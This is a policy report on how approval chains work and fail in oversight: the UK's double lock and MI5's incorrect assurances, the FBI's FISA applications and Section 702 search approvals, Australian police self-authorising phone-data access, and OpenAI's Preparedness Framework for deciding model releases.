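Ratification has a different weakness, because the judge relies on the people who acted to report the case and cannot quash a warrant without knowing about it. IPCO's annual report for 2018 included an urgent case in which nobody sought a judge's approval afterwards. Such a lapse is discovered only if the authority reports it or someone finds it in the files. A few authorities made a similar mistake in 2024 by failing to notify IPCO on time that they had authorised informants to commit crimes. Automatically sending a list of urgent approvals to the judge's office would remove the need to rely on anyone remembering to report them.

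### When the approver relies on the applicant's word

Before issuing an interception warrant, a Secretary of State must consider whether the agency has satisfactory arrangements for protecting what it collects, including limits on copying and rules on deletion. The minister does not inspect MI5's computers and has to rely largely on what MI5 says about them.

For several years, MI5 gave incorrect assurances about how it handled material obtained under warrants. It kept such material in a computer system where it could not be confident that staff were reviewing and deleting data as the law required. People inside MI5 had identified the risk well before it told IPCO in February 2019. Until then, Home Secretaries issued warrants believing that the safeguards worked, and from 2018 Judicial Commissioners approved warrants on the same basis.

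Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. In January 2023 the Tribunal found serious failings at MI5 from late 2014 until April 2019. It also found that the Home Office had received enough warning by December 2016 to look into the problem, but that the Home Secretary had failed to make adequate enquiries. The Tribunal ruled that the Home Secretary had issued warrants unlawfully, but it declined to quash them.

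The double lock gave no protection here because the minister and the judge both relied on MI5's account. A third approver reading the same papers, even the prime minister, would probably have made the same mistake. Someone needed to examine the computer system, or at least to press MI5 once the warnings arrived. IPCO had been inspecting MI5 since 2017 but learned of the failings from MI5 itself.

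Missing storage devices raise a similar doubt about safeguards. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to account for their memory sticks, laptops and other portable devices. Both were missing a considerable number, some of which might have held top secret material, though most were protected by encryption or a PIN. By the time of IPCO's report for 2025, GCHQ estimated its losses "in the thousands", according to *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026). GCHQ blamed poor record-keeping and said it had since fixed the problem.

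MI5 has also misled its overseers about an informant known as Agent X. It told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who works for it, although an officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an agent. Starmer told Parliament in *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025) that the High Court had concluded in July 2025 that MI5 misled the court itself, the Tribunal and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner. The Commissioner then did his own investigation and sent the full version of his report to the prime minister a year later (IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026).

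Honest applicants can be wrong too. Martin also describes how GCHQ wrongly linked members of the public to terrorism because an unusual app made its method of finding suspects unreliable. Officers stopped people at ports or airports on five occasions, copied the contents of their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO accepted that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem, so a more senior approver would have been no more likely to spot it.

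An approver can at least insist on seeing the facts that matter most to the decision. American companies sometimes hold years of a person's messages, so a request to one may bring in far more than ordinary interception would. IPCO thought MI5 was giving this too little weight. MI5 offered to have its investigators record the period each request covered, and suggested inspectors could look at the records later. IPCO disagreed and used its legal powers to make every authority give the judge the period for each new target at the start.

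## US foreign intelligence surveillance: senior signatures on faulty applications

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) allows the FBI to tap the phones and read the emails of people in the United States whom it believes to be acting for a foreign power. As under the British double lock, a senior official and a judge must both agree. The American sign-off chain is longer, because several agents and lawyers handle an application before it reaches them:

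1. The case agent, who runs the investigation, asks for surveillance and supplies the facts.
2. A lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division drafts the application from those facts and asks about gaps.
3. The case agent checks each factual statement against the documents, and the agent's supervisor confirms that this has happened.
4. An FBI agent, often one at headquarters, swears that the facts are true.
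5. A senior FBI official, usually the director or deputy director, certifies that the aim is to gather foreign intelligence and that ordinary methods could not reasonably obtain it.
6. The Attorney General, the deputy or the head of the National Security Division approves the application.
7. A judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether there is probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

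An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, after which the FBI has to apply again. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the judge hears only from the government.

### A document for every fact

The check in the third step is called the Woods Procedures, after Michael Woods of the FBI, who helped devise them. The FBI adopted them in 2001 after finding errors in many of its counterterrorism applications, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OIG Lacks Confidence in FBI's Adherence to Woods Procedures*. The case agent has to keep a "Woods File" with a document supporting each factual claim in the application and the results of required database searches. Under FBI policy, applications should be "scrupulously accurate", as Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's Inspector General, wrote in *A Message from the Inspector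 General* (2021).

The procedures cover only what the application states, so an agent can have a supporting document for every sentence and still leave out the most important fact.

### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 and 2017 the FBI obtained four successive orders to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of working with Russia. The Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), later reviewed the applications, examining more than a million documents and holding over 170 interviews with more than 100 witnesses (DOJ OIG, 2019).

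DOJ OIG's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) identified 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI cited Page's dealings with Russian intelligence officers as grounds for suspicion but did not tell the court that he had been an approved contact of another American agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about some of his dealings with them. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Steele's main source contradicted parts of those reports in a January 2017 FBI interview, but the later renewals did not mention the contradictions.

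The Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the case agents had intended to mislead anyone, but was not satisfied with their explanations. The Justice Department later told the court that, at least by the last two applications, there had not been enough evidence for probable cause.

These applications received more attention from senior officials than most. James Comey, the FBI director, certified the first three and his deputy certified the fourth. Three officials approved them for the Justice Department, and a different judge granted each one. But they all read documents that others had prepared from the case agents' account, so the same omission misled them all, much as MI5's assurances had misled ministers and judges in Britain.

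Some reviewers asked good questions. The lawyer drafting the first application asked whether Page had worked with another agency. The case agent replied that the relationship was old and outside the scope of the application, and the lawyer left it out. Before the last renewal, the agent who would swear to the facts asked whether Page had been a source for that agency. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, altered an email to say that Page had not been a source, and later pleaded guilty to doing so. Either reviewer would probably have found the problem by checking the other agency's records directly.

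A senior Justice Department official had more success when he pressed the FBI on whether Steele had political backers. His questions led to a footnote in the application about the likely motive of the person who had hired Steele. The official could tell from the draft that this information was missing, but he could not have learned from it that Page had previously worked with another agency.

### Twenty-nine applications, then seven thousand

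The Page case might have been exceptional, so the Inspector General examined a sample of 29 applications to monitor other Americans. The applications dated from October 2014 to September 2019, according to *What DOJ Memo Means For Defense Attys Tackling Wiretaps* (Baker, Maimin and Garces, 2020). Auditors compared each application with its Woods File. They did not look for facts that agents had left out, and at this stage they did not judge whether the errors mattered.

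The FBI could not find the files for four of the 29 applications, and three of those files may never have existed. The other 25 applications all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, an average of about 20 each, according to Horowitz (2020) in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reported that the FBI accepted the findings.

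The FBI and the Justice Department had been running their own accuracy reviews for years. These had found about 390 problems in 39 of the 42 applications whose review reports the auditors read, but FBI headquarters had not looked for patterns in the results. The reviewers also told field offices in advance which files they would check. The national security blog emptywheel (2020) argued that this made the reviews a test of paperwork, and that reviewers should first collect a selection of files without notice. An agent who knows an inspection is coming can add missing documents, which hides whether anyone checked the facts before the application went to court.

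The third review, published in September 2021, examined the same 29 applications in more depth and added a much larger group. DOJ OIG's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) found 209 errors in the 29 applications, four of which the Justice Department considered material. It also found over 200 more instances of a statement without adequate support in the Woods File, although the FBI later located the support elsewhere. Klehm and Kurup (2021) noted in *Justice Department IG Releases Audit of FISA Procedures* that this made more than 400 failures to follow the procedures. Of the more than 7,000 applications in the larger group, at least 183 had a missing or incomplete Woods File.

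The supervisors were supposed to catch such problems, but their reviews generally left no evidence of "thoroughness or completeness", according to a passage of the audit quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ watchdog finds 'significant lapse'*. Their signatures therefore recorded approval without showing whether they had opened the files.

The Justice Department counted about 2% of the errors in the sample as material, so most would probably not have changed a judge's decision. But the most serious failures in the Page case were omissions, and comparing an application with its own file is a poor way to find those. The two later reviews are therefore of little use for estimating how often agents left out facts that weakened their case.

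### How the FBI and the court responded

In December 2019 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, ordered more than 40 corrective actions. The most relevant one requires agents and their supervisors to confirm that they have told the Justice Department's lawyers about anything that could cast doubt on an application. The department promised a 50% increase in oversight posts, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ review finds 'material errors or omissions' in 2019 FISA applications*. It also began "completeness reviews", in which its lawyers check the FBI's records for important facts that an application left out.

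The court publicly rebuked the FBI that December and ordered it to explain how it would make its applications reliable. In March 2020 it barred FBI and Justice Department staff who were under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from preparing applications. After the Inspector General's memorandum on the 29 applications, the court ordered the government to assess whether the errors were material, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order Granting Extension Of Time* (2020) recounts.

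Since 2024, Congress has also required the judge who first approved surveillance of an American to hear any request to extend it, if practicable. In the Page case, each renewal had gone to a different judge. A judge who remembers the first application is better able to ask whether the surveillance has produced what the FBI predicted.

### When the Attorney General can act first

In an emergency, FISA lets the Attorney General authorise surveillance before a judge has approved it, provided there is too little time to get an order and the facts are strong enough to support one. Unlike the British police rules, FISA does not lower the rank required to make the decision in an emergency. The deputy attorney general can act in the Attorney General's place, and so can the head of the National Security Division if the Attorney General has designated that official.

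When authorising emergency surveillance, the Attorney General must have someone inform a judge at the time, and the government must file a full application as soon as practicable and within seven days. Without a court order, the surveillance must stop after seven days, or earlier if the judge refuses the application or the FBI has obtained the information it sought. The original Act set the limit at 24 hours, and Congress raised it to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The British deadline for urgent interception is shorter.

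The penalty for a mistaken emergency is fairly severe. If no court order follows, the government generally cannot disclose what it collected or use it as evidence, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury. The judge must also normally notify any American named in the application, although the government can ask to delay or waive the notice. Few people under secret surveillance are ever told about it, so the prospect of notice gives officials a strong reason not to invoke the emergency power for a weak case.

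### Searching for Americans in data the government already has

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the court approves the overall procedures once a year. The agencies also pick up messages that Americans exchange with those targets, and the FBI can search its share of the collection for an American's name, phone number or email address.

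A search must aim to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored, and be likely to succeed based on specific facts. For years the FBI often ignored this standard. Its staff searched for people arrested during protests in 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2018 the court found that the FBI's search procedures, as applied, violated both the statute and the Constitution.

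The FBI then introduced approval levels, which Congress extended and wrote into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes the resulting rules:

| What the FBI wants to search for | Who must approve first | When the requirement began |
|---|---|---|
| A foreigner | Nobody | – |
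| An American | FBI lawyer (the law would also allow a supervisor) | 2024 law |
| An American religious organisation or a prominent member of one | FBI lawyer | FBI rule in 2022, then 2024 law |
| Many terms at once (a batch job) | FBI lawyer | FBI rule in 2021 for 100 or more searches and 2023 for all batches, then 2024 law |
| An American elected official, government appointee, candidate, political organisation or journalist | Deputy director, plus a senior FBI lawyer under FBI policy | FBI rule in 2022, then 2024 law |

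The person running a search for an American can skip approval if they reasonably believe the search could help avert a threat to life or serious injury. The Act also wrote several other FBI practices into law, including annual training, a written reason before each search for an American, and escalating penalties for staff who break the rules. It banned searches solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions. If the FBI searches for a member of Congress, it must promptly tell that member and congressional leaders, though the director can withhold the notice to protect an investigation.

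Political appointees may not take part in approving batch jobs or searches for politicians, journalists and religious figures. The FBI says its director is its only political appointee, so the deputy director is the highest approver. But the ban depends on how the government classifies a position. Dan Bongino, a former podcast host and Trump supporter, became deputy director in March 2025 though he had never been a career FBI employee. The FBI appointed him to a career position, so he could approve these searches.

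### Whether the search approvals work

The evidence is strongest for batch jobs, where one bad decision can lead to thousands of improper searches. Justice Department reviewers found tens of thousands of improper searches from batches run between 2019 and 2021. Lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023, and DOJ OIG's 2025 review counted two batches since then that failed the legal standard. Between March 2022 and May 2025, 243 batches had approval, and staff claimed an emergency for only three.

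The change in the law also coincided with better compliance for individual searches. Reviewers checked all 9,089 searches that the FBI labelled as concerning Americans in the year after April 2024 and found that 127 (1.4%) broke the rules. Sixty-eight failed the legal standard, more than half of them because of typos. Only 18 lacked enough facts to justify a search. In another 12, the employee had approval for a limited search but forgot to apply the limits. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a slightly higher compliance rate of 98.9%.

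These rates exclude searches that the FBI mislabelled. In samples of more than 11,000 searches marked as concerning foreigners, reviewers found 66 that concerned Americans, and most of those had no approval. The person who wants to run the search chooses the label, which determines the approval level.

A similar problem affected seven searches relating to journalists. The employee correctly wrote on the form that the deputy director had to approve them. An FBI lawyer approved the form without reminding the employee to get the deputy director's approval, and the employee ran the searches without marking them as sensitive in the computer system. The system prompts for the date of that approval only if the user indicates that a search needs it. If the system had read the approval form, it could have blocked all seven searches.

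Paul Abbate, the deputy director until January 2025, told the Inspector General that he read these requests in detail and asked whether the FBI could get the information by less intrusive means. He sent some back for changes and refused several. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. Nobody can check these numbers because the FBI keeps no record of requests it does not approve. Witnesses also said some requests waited weeks or months, though several thought the delay reasonable for such sensitive searches.

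Approval rules can also miss an activity that nobody has classed as needing approval. From 2014, FBI analysts could use a filter to pick out one person's messages from their search results. In February 2025 the Justice Department decided that using the filter counted as a new search. Until then, the system had not required a reason or an approval, or logged each use. The department thought most of these searches would have met the legal standard, but it has no way to count them.

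The FBI also made changes besides the approval requirement, so approval cannot explain all of the improvement. The FBI's systems used to include Section 702 data in searches automatically, and many staff searched it without realising. In 2021 the FBI required staff to opt in to searching that data. It also stopped letting them choose their reason for a search from a menu, after the court questioned whether a ready-made answer could show why a particular search was justified. The Inspector General did not try to measure the effect of each reform separately.

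### Fewer searches, perhaps too few

FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. These figures come from a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff report, *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), on which the board had not voted. Searches for politicians, journalists, religious figures and similar sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested that operational need and growing familiarity with the rules might explain the increase, but had not formally studied it.

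Much of the overall decline came before the 2024 law. Justice Department officials said the fall since 2023 might be due to the work involved in getting approval, fatigue from constant audits, and fear of punishment for an honest mistake. They also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data by hand to avoid running a search. The Supreme Court welcomed this kind of friction in *Giordano*, but officials worry that it now also stops searches that could reveal a threat. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has systematically studied how many of the searches that staff no longer run would have been justified.

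Each search for an American now gets one review beforehand and two afterwards, one by the FBI's own auditors and one by Justice Department lawyers. DOJ OIG thought the two later reviews overlapped too much, and found that the FBI's audit office had always been short of staff. In March 2025 the FBI told the office's employees that the office would become part of another division and lose its assistant director, who resigned the following month. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every search only until April 2026 at the latest.

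### The law lapses, but collection continues

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to renew it. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service explains that existing orders stay in force under the transition rules until they run out. The restrictions on searches also continue to apply to activity under those orders. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center for Justice's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

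Leading members of both parties want to restore the law before the new Congress takes office. Some hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, a plan Baratta (2026) criticised in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*. On 18 November, it was still undecided whether the bill would include it. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates oppose renewal without major reforms.

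The main dispute is whether a judge, rather than an FBI lawyer, should approve searches for Americans. In February 2025 a federal district court held that the Constitution generally requires a warrant for these searches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Wray, then FBI director, had objected to a warrant requirement because agents usually run the searches early in an investigation, before they have enough evidence for a warrant. His objection has some force, since a search may be how the FBI learns that an American is in contact with a foreign spy. But without a warrant requirement, agents can read an American's private messages on less evidence than they would need to tap that person's phone.

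If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual FISA order for each target once the existing orders expire. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. No Attorney General could personally consider that many applications, and many of the targets would not meet the stricter legal test for an individual order.

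## Australia: police approving their own access to phone data

Australian police still approve their own requests for communications data, whereas Britain moved approval of most police requests to an independent office in 2019. Under the *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979*, an investigator who wants to know whom a suspect has called, or where the suspect's phone is, asks an authorised officer in the same agency. If the officer agrees, the phone company hands over the data without a judge seeing the request.

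The agency's head, its deputy heads and anyone in a position that the agency has formally designated can approve access, according to a 2012 amendment reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal. For existing records, the officer must be satisfied that access is reasonably necessary to enforce the criminal law, find a missing person, or enforce laws that impose fines or protect public revenue. The test is stricter for data that does not exist yet, such as a phone's live location. The police must be investigating an offence that the Act lists as serious or one punishable by at least three years in prison, and an authorisation lasts at most 45 days.

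In either case the officer must also be satisfied that the intrusion is justifiable and proportionate. The agency has to keep records showing this, and they should be detailed enough to convince a reasonable outsider, as the current Commonwealth Ombudsman explains in *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance* (Anderson, 2025). The Ombudsman has inspected a sample of these records every year since October 2015. Inspectors check that the officer had enough information to make the decision and considered what the Act requires, but they don't judge whether the decision was right.

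### Pings in Canberra

ACT Policing is the branch of the Australian Federal Police (AFP) that does ordinary police work in Canberra and the surrounding territory. From about 2007, its intelligence staff could use an online portal to "ping" a phone, meaning to ask the phone company for the phone's current location. AFP rules required all such requests to go through a central compliance team, but ACT Policing handled its own.

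In January 2020 the AFP told the Ombudsman, Manthorpe, that it had found about 800 of these requests, and he opened an investigation. His report, *Australian Federal Police's (AFP) use and administration of telecommunications data powers* (2021), covers 1,713 pings between 13 October 2015 and 3 January 2020. He could confirm that nine of them were compliant.

| Result | Pings |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 9 |
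| Not compliant | 91 |
| Authorisation found, but records too poor to tell | 1,201 |
| No matching authorisation found | 412 |

Even the nine passed only a narrow test, that a written authorisation covering the ping existed beforehand. All 135 authorisations that Manthorpe examined from this period had some defect. In 119 cases he found no record of what the authorising officer had been told, and in 112 he found no sign that the officer had thought about privacy.

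Most of the 1,201 doubtful pings had an authorisation with no time on it, so nobody could tell whether the officer had signed it before or after the ping. The figures therefore don't prove that most were unlawful. But ACT Policing's written procedures accepted approval after the event, although the Act requires a written authorisation before the police contact the phone company. One morning in 2012, an authorising officer answered a request from the previous afternoon with "Hope this proceeded without my approval".

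Other emails suggest that the officers saw pings as cheap and convenient. In 2013, staff were looking for a man whose phone would have cost about $1,000 to locate out of hours. They seem to have decided to ping his girlfriend's phone for $6 instead and hope that the couple were together, though nothing in the emails linked her to the offence. Staff also acted as if a ping that found nothing needed no authorisation. After one set of 20 pings, they prepared a retrospective approval for only the 17 that had worked.

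The approvers were little better prepared. In 2016 an officer who had approved many of the requests asked for help finding out what they were supposed to consider. The following year, an authorising officer told an applicant to explain why call records would not be enough, adding that the reason was usually "timeliness". The applicant sent the request back citing timeliness, and the officer approved it within two minutes. From 2012 onwards, some supervisors sent emails telling staff to stop pinging phones without approval, but practice barely changed.

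The AFP's central team could have stopped this much earlier, because it learned in 2010 that ACT Policing was approving its own pings. It asked for the numbers to include in the annual report to the minister, and ACT Policing kept sending its paper authorisations until 2018. The central team stored these in boxes, and most of the annual reports left the pings out. Manthorpe attributed much of this to turnover among the staff who knew about the arrangement. Staff noticed the pings again in 2017 and 2018, but the AFP still did not tell the Ombudsman.

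Manthorpe's inspectors had visited every year since 2015 without seeing any of these records, because they chose their samples from what the AFP gave them. An audit the AFP commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC found far fewer failures than Manthorpe did. PwC had not checked whether officers considered privacy, or whether staff had pinged the phone number the officer approved.

The AFP has since removed portal access for everyone outside the central team, which now handles all requests for phone data. ACT Policing's *AFP management of telecommunication requests* notes that the AFP accepted all eight of Manthorpe's recommendations. They included getting legal advice on whether any prosecution had relied on unlawful pings, and taking the power away from authorising officers with repeated serious failures.

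Manthorpe had doubts about two of the remedies. The AFP's new annual audit treated an officer's privacy reasons as "preferably included (but not fully enforced)", though the Act requires officers to consider privacy and agencies to keep records showing that they did. The central team's system collected a phone's location repeatedly, while the portal could collect it just once, so the better-supervised method could be more intrusive. Still, the AFP's record seems to have improved. Inspectors made no findings about its use of phone data in 2023–24 and only three suggestions the following year.

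### An approver missing from the list

Requiring a senior approver protects little if nobody checks who has the authority to approve. At the AFP, the commissioner can give that authority only to senior executives and must do so in writing. In 2015 the written list left out everyone at ACT Policing by mistake. One officer there, who believed they were on the list, approved 116 requests in the period inspectors examined and many more going back to March. These approvals were separate from the 1,713 pings.

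The AFP corrected the list that October, but by April 2018 it had still not quarantined the data and was seeking legal advice about using it. That same year it discovered that the list had again omitted a key ACT Policing position, which left the branch without a valid approver. The officers had no legal power to approve any of the requests, however carefully they may have considered them. Software that compared the approver's name with the current list before sending a request to the phone company would have caught both mistakes.

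### A journalist's call records

The right approver also has to receive the request, so somebody has to notice what kind of request it is. Since October 2015, police who want a journalist's phone data to identify a source have needed a warrant from a judge, magistrate or tribunal member. The public interest in issuing the warrant must outweigh the public interest in keeping the source confidential. A "public interest advocate" appointed by the prime minister can make submissions about the application.

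In early 2017, the AFP unit that investigates staff misconduct obtained a journalist's call records without a warrant while trying to find the source of a leak. In the letter reporting the breach to the Ombudsman, the Australian Federal Police (2017) said the officer responsible was unfamiliar with the warrant requirement. The commissioner, Andrew Colvin, announced the breach two days later and called it human error. According to BuzzFeed, he said the AFP had not told the journalist or punished the officer.

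Manthorpe's *A report on the Commonwealth Ombudsman's inspection of the Australian Federal Police* (2017), the Ombudsman's account of the breach, shows how a request can pass through several people without any of them recognising the problem. The applicant had no formal training in phone data and had worked out the process from the AFP's intranet. The unit rarely made such requests, its staff rotated, and new arrivals could wait months for an induction that did not cover the subject. The AFP had written a checklist for authorising officers that covered journalists' sources, but it was optional and nobody used it. The standard forms did not mention the warrant. The AFP reviewed the case only after another agency prompted it to.

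In response, the AFP raised the rank needed to approve access under a journalist warrant, so that only 54 of its 190 authorising officers could do so. This would not have prevented the breach, because the higher rank matters only once the police have a warrant, and nobody had realised that they needed one. More usefully, the AFP made training compulsory for authorising officers and changed its electronic forms to include questions about journalists' sources and block any request that needs a warrant. Manthorpe wanted the forms to flag any request that might concern a journalist, so that the AFP's legal staff, rather than the applicant, could decide whether it needed a warrant. When inspectors returned in September 2018, they were satisfied with how the AFP was handling these warrants.

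The rule is hard to apply. Manthorpe considered only one of the four authorisations in the case a clear breach. On a literal reading, police need the warrant only for data about the journalist or the journalist's employer. They could look for the source in other people's phone records without one, as they did under two of the authorisations.

Northern Territory Police later made the same mistake four times. The previous edition of *Ombudsman Oversight of Covert Electronic Surveillance* (Anderson, 2024) describes how the force obtained data about a journalist and a source while the usual authorising officer was on leave. The applicant, the stand-in officer and the analyst all failed to ask whether they needed a warrant. Inspectors had criticised the force's guidance and controls for these warrants every year since 2019–20. The force has now agreed to train all its authorising officers.

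### Missing reasons and spoken approvals

The latest findings, which reached Parliament in March 2026, suggest that many authorising officers still do not record why they approved a request. Anderson's inspectors examined phone data requests at 22 agencies in 2024–25, and at eight of them the records were not good enough to show that officers had considered what the Act requires. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman concerned with records justifying use of covert surveillance powers* (2026) says he was most concerned about powers that agencies approve internally.

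Victoria Police has received recommendations on this subject for six years in a row, and Queensland Police has received adverse findings for seven. Most of the records inspectors read at the two forces did not contain enough information to justify the request. The year before, many authorisations in Victoria consisted only of the word "approved". The parts of Victoria Police that used the power most rejected few requests. Since the applications were often poor, officers should have rejected more. Both forces have accepted the recommendations, and Queensland's record has begun to improve.

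Some agencies deny that they did anything wrong. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, a police watchdog in New South Wales, relied on the reasons in its first authorisation for eight consecutive authorisations. It argued that the need for the data had not changed and that the officer understood this. That may be true, but a person under surveillance for most of a year has lost more privacy than the first authorisation allowed for, and the file should show that someone considered this.

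The dispute with New South Wales Police is more serious. Inspectors found 24 authorisations for future phone data in cases about public order offences that carried only a fine. The police had relied on the common-law offence of conspiracy to bring these cases within the power. As in the journalist cases, access depended on how the police classified their own request, but here they did so knowingly. Anderson saw a "not insignificant risk" that a court would find this use of conspiracy unlawful, and recommended that the force stop. It refused, and he has said he will raise the matter again at future inspections.

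New South Wales Police has also used spoken approvals. In 2016–17, inspectors found five cases of officers obtaining data urgently or out of hours on a spoken approval, with only some completing the paperwork afterwards. One part of the force did this routinely and logged the approvals, according to iTnews' *Police cop the most blame for illegal telco metadata searches*. The Ombudsman did not believe the Act allowed this, because an authorisation has to be written or electronic. In June 2018, the force formally ended spoken approval for searches of a national database of phone subscribers, but inspectors later found it had not yet put the change into practice, according to iTnews' *Australian police, regulators continue unlawfully accessing metadata*.

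Officers can also widen an approval verbally after it has been given. At the state's Independent Commission Against Corruption, authorising officers verbally changed how often the agency collected a phone's location and kept no record of the changes. The agency has agreed to write these changes down. New South Wales Police rejected a similar recommendation, partly because it would be difficult to follow during operations.

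Australian police do need outside approval to read texts, emails and voicemails that a phone company has stored. A judge or tribunal member must issue a warrant, and in 2024–25 Anderson found no serious or systemic problems with these warrants. He made no recommendations or suggestions about them to the police in New South Wales, Victoria or Queensland, whose internal approvals he criticised. Having to persuade an outsider probably makes officers explain their reasons more carefully, but they also have more time to do so because these warrants are much rarer. All the agencies together obtained 1,252 in 2018–19, while the AFP alone reported 4,707 authorisations for future phone data that year.

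## OpenAI: who decides whether a model is released

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive, or someone the chief executive picks, decides whether to release a model, however dangerous it is. The framework, the second version of a policy first published in December 2023, concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tests for three kinds of ability that could cause harm on this scale: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and accelerating AI research, including the model's own improvement.

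### From test results to a release

The sign-off chain for a new model works as follows:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and determines whether the model has reached a capability threshold. It can ask for deeper testing first, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report. This sets out how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much residual risk remains.
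4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes changes.
5. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

The board of directors can reverse the decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from the company's leadership.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Safety Advisory Group as a team of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group has the final word on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, important agents that only its own staff use, and major changes such as releasing a model's weights. It does not cover a release whose risks an existing Safeguards Report already addresses.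 Someone therefore has to notice that a release is unusual and bring it to the group. Australian police failed at a similar step when nobody recognised that a request for a journalist's records needed a warrant.

### An advisory group that cannot delay a launch

The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Members who want another term depend on the person whose launches they review, so they are less secure than Britain's Judicial Commissioners. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which discourages the group from recommending a long delay.

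The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", so it cannot block a launch by withholding its advice, and leadership can decide without it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a committee that could delay forever would in effect have a veto. But unlike British police who go ahead without a judge, OpenAI's leadership does not have to claim urgency under the framework or have its decision ratified afterwards.

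The framework also sets no minimum rank for the chief executive's delegate. Nothing in it would stop the chief executive from delegating a launch decision to the executive in charge of the product.

Employees provide a modest check on leadership. OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning, and staff can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive information. They could therefore find out that leadership had overruled the group, and they can report suspected breaches of the framework. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but not the group's recommendation.

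### High and Critical models have the same approver

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. The table shows both thresholds for cyberattacks.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
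| High | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Security controls during development, and safeguards before public release and large-scale internal use | Chief executive or delegate |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Chief executive or delegate |

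OpenAI needs stronger safeguards sooner for a model that reaches its Critical threshold than for one that reaches only High. Reaching either threshold doesn't change who gives approval. British law, by contrast, generally requires a more senior or independent approver for more intrusive surveillance.

Under OpenAI's rule, the decision is already made at the top of the company, so no more senior executive could approve it, but OpenAI could have required approval from the board, which is above the chief executive, for Critical models. Instead, the board can reverse a decision. The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" but does not require anyone to tell it about a release in advance. The approver is the same even for a release of the weights, which a late reversal could not undo.

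Leadership can also accept weaker safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions are useful, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

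### A fast track for new dangers

OpenAI's fast track is for responding to a danger that develops suddenly, such as when staff learn that a model is less safe than they thought. The Safety Advisory Group urgently processes reports of the danger, and its chair works with leadership on an immediate response. This differs from urgent procedures in surveillance law, which let officers start surveillance sooner.

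A fast track is better suited to restrictions than to releases, because a mistaken restriction is usually easier to undo. But the fast track does not give the chair the power to stop anything. If the chief executive disagrees that there is an emergency, the chair can only try to persuade the chief executive or alert the board. The framework has no fast track for releases, and leadership has little need for one because it can already decide without the group.

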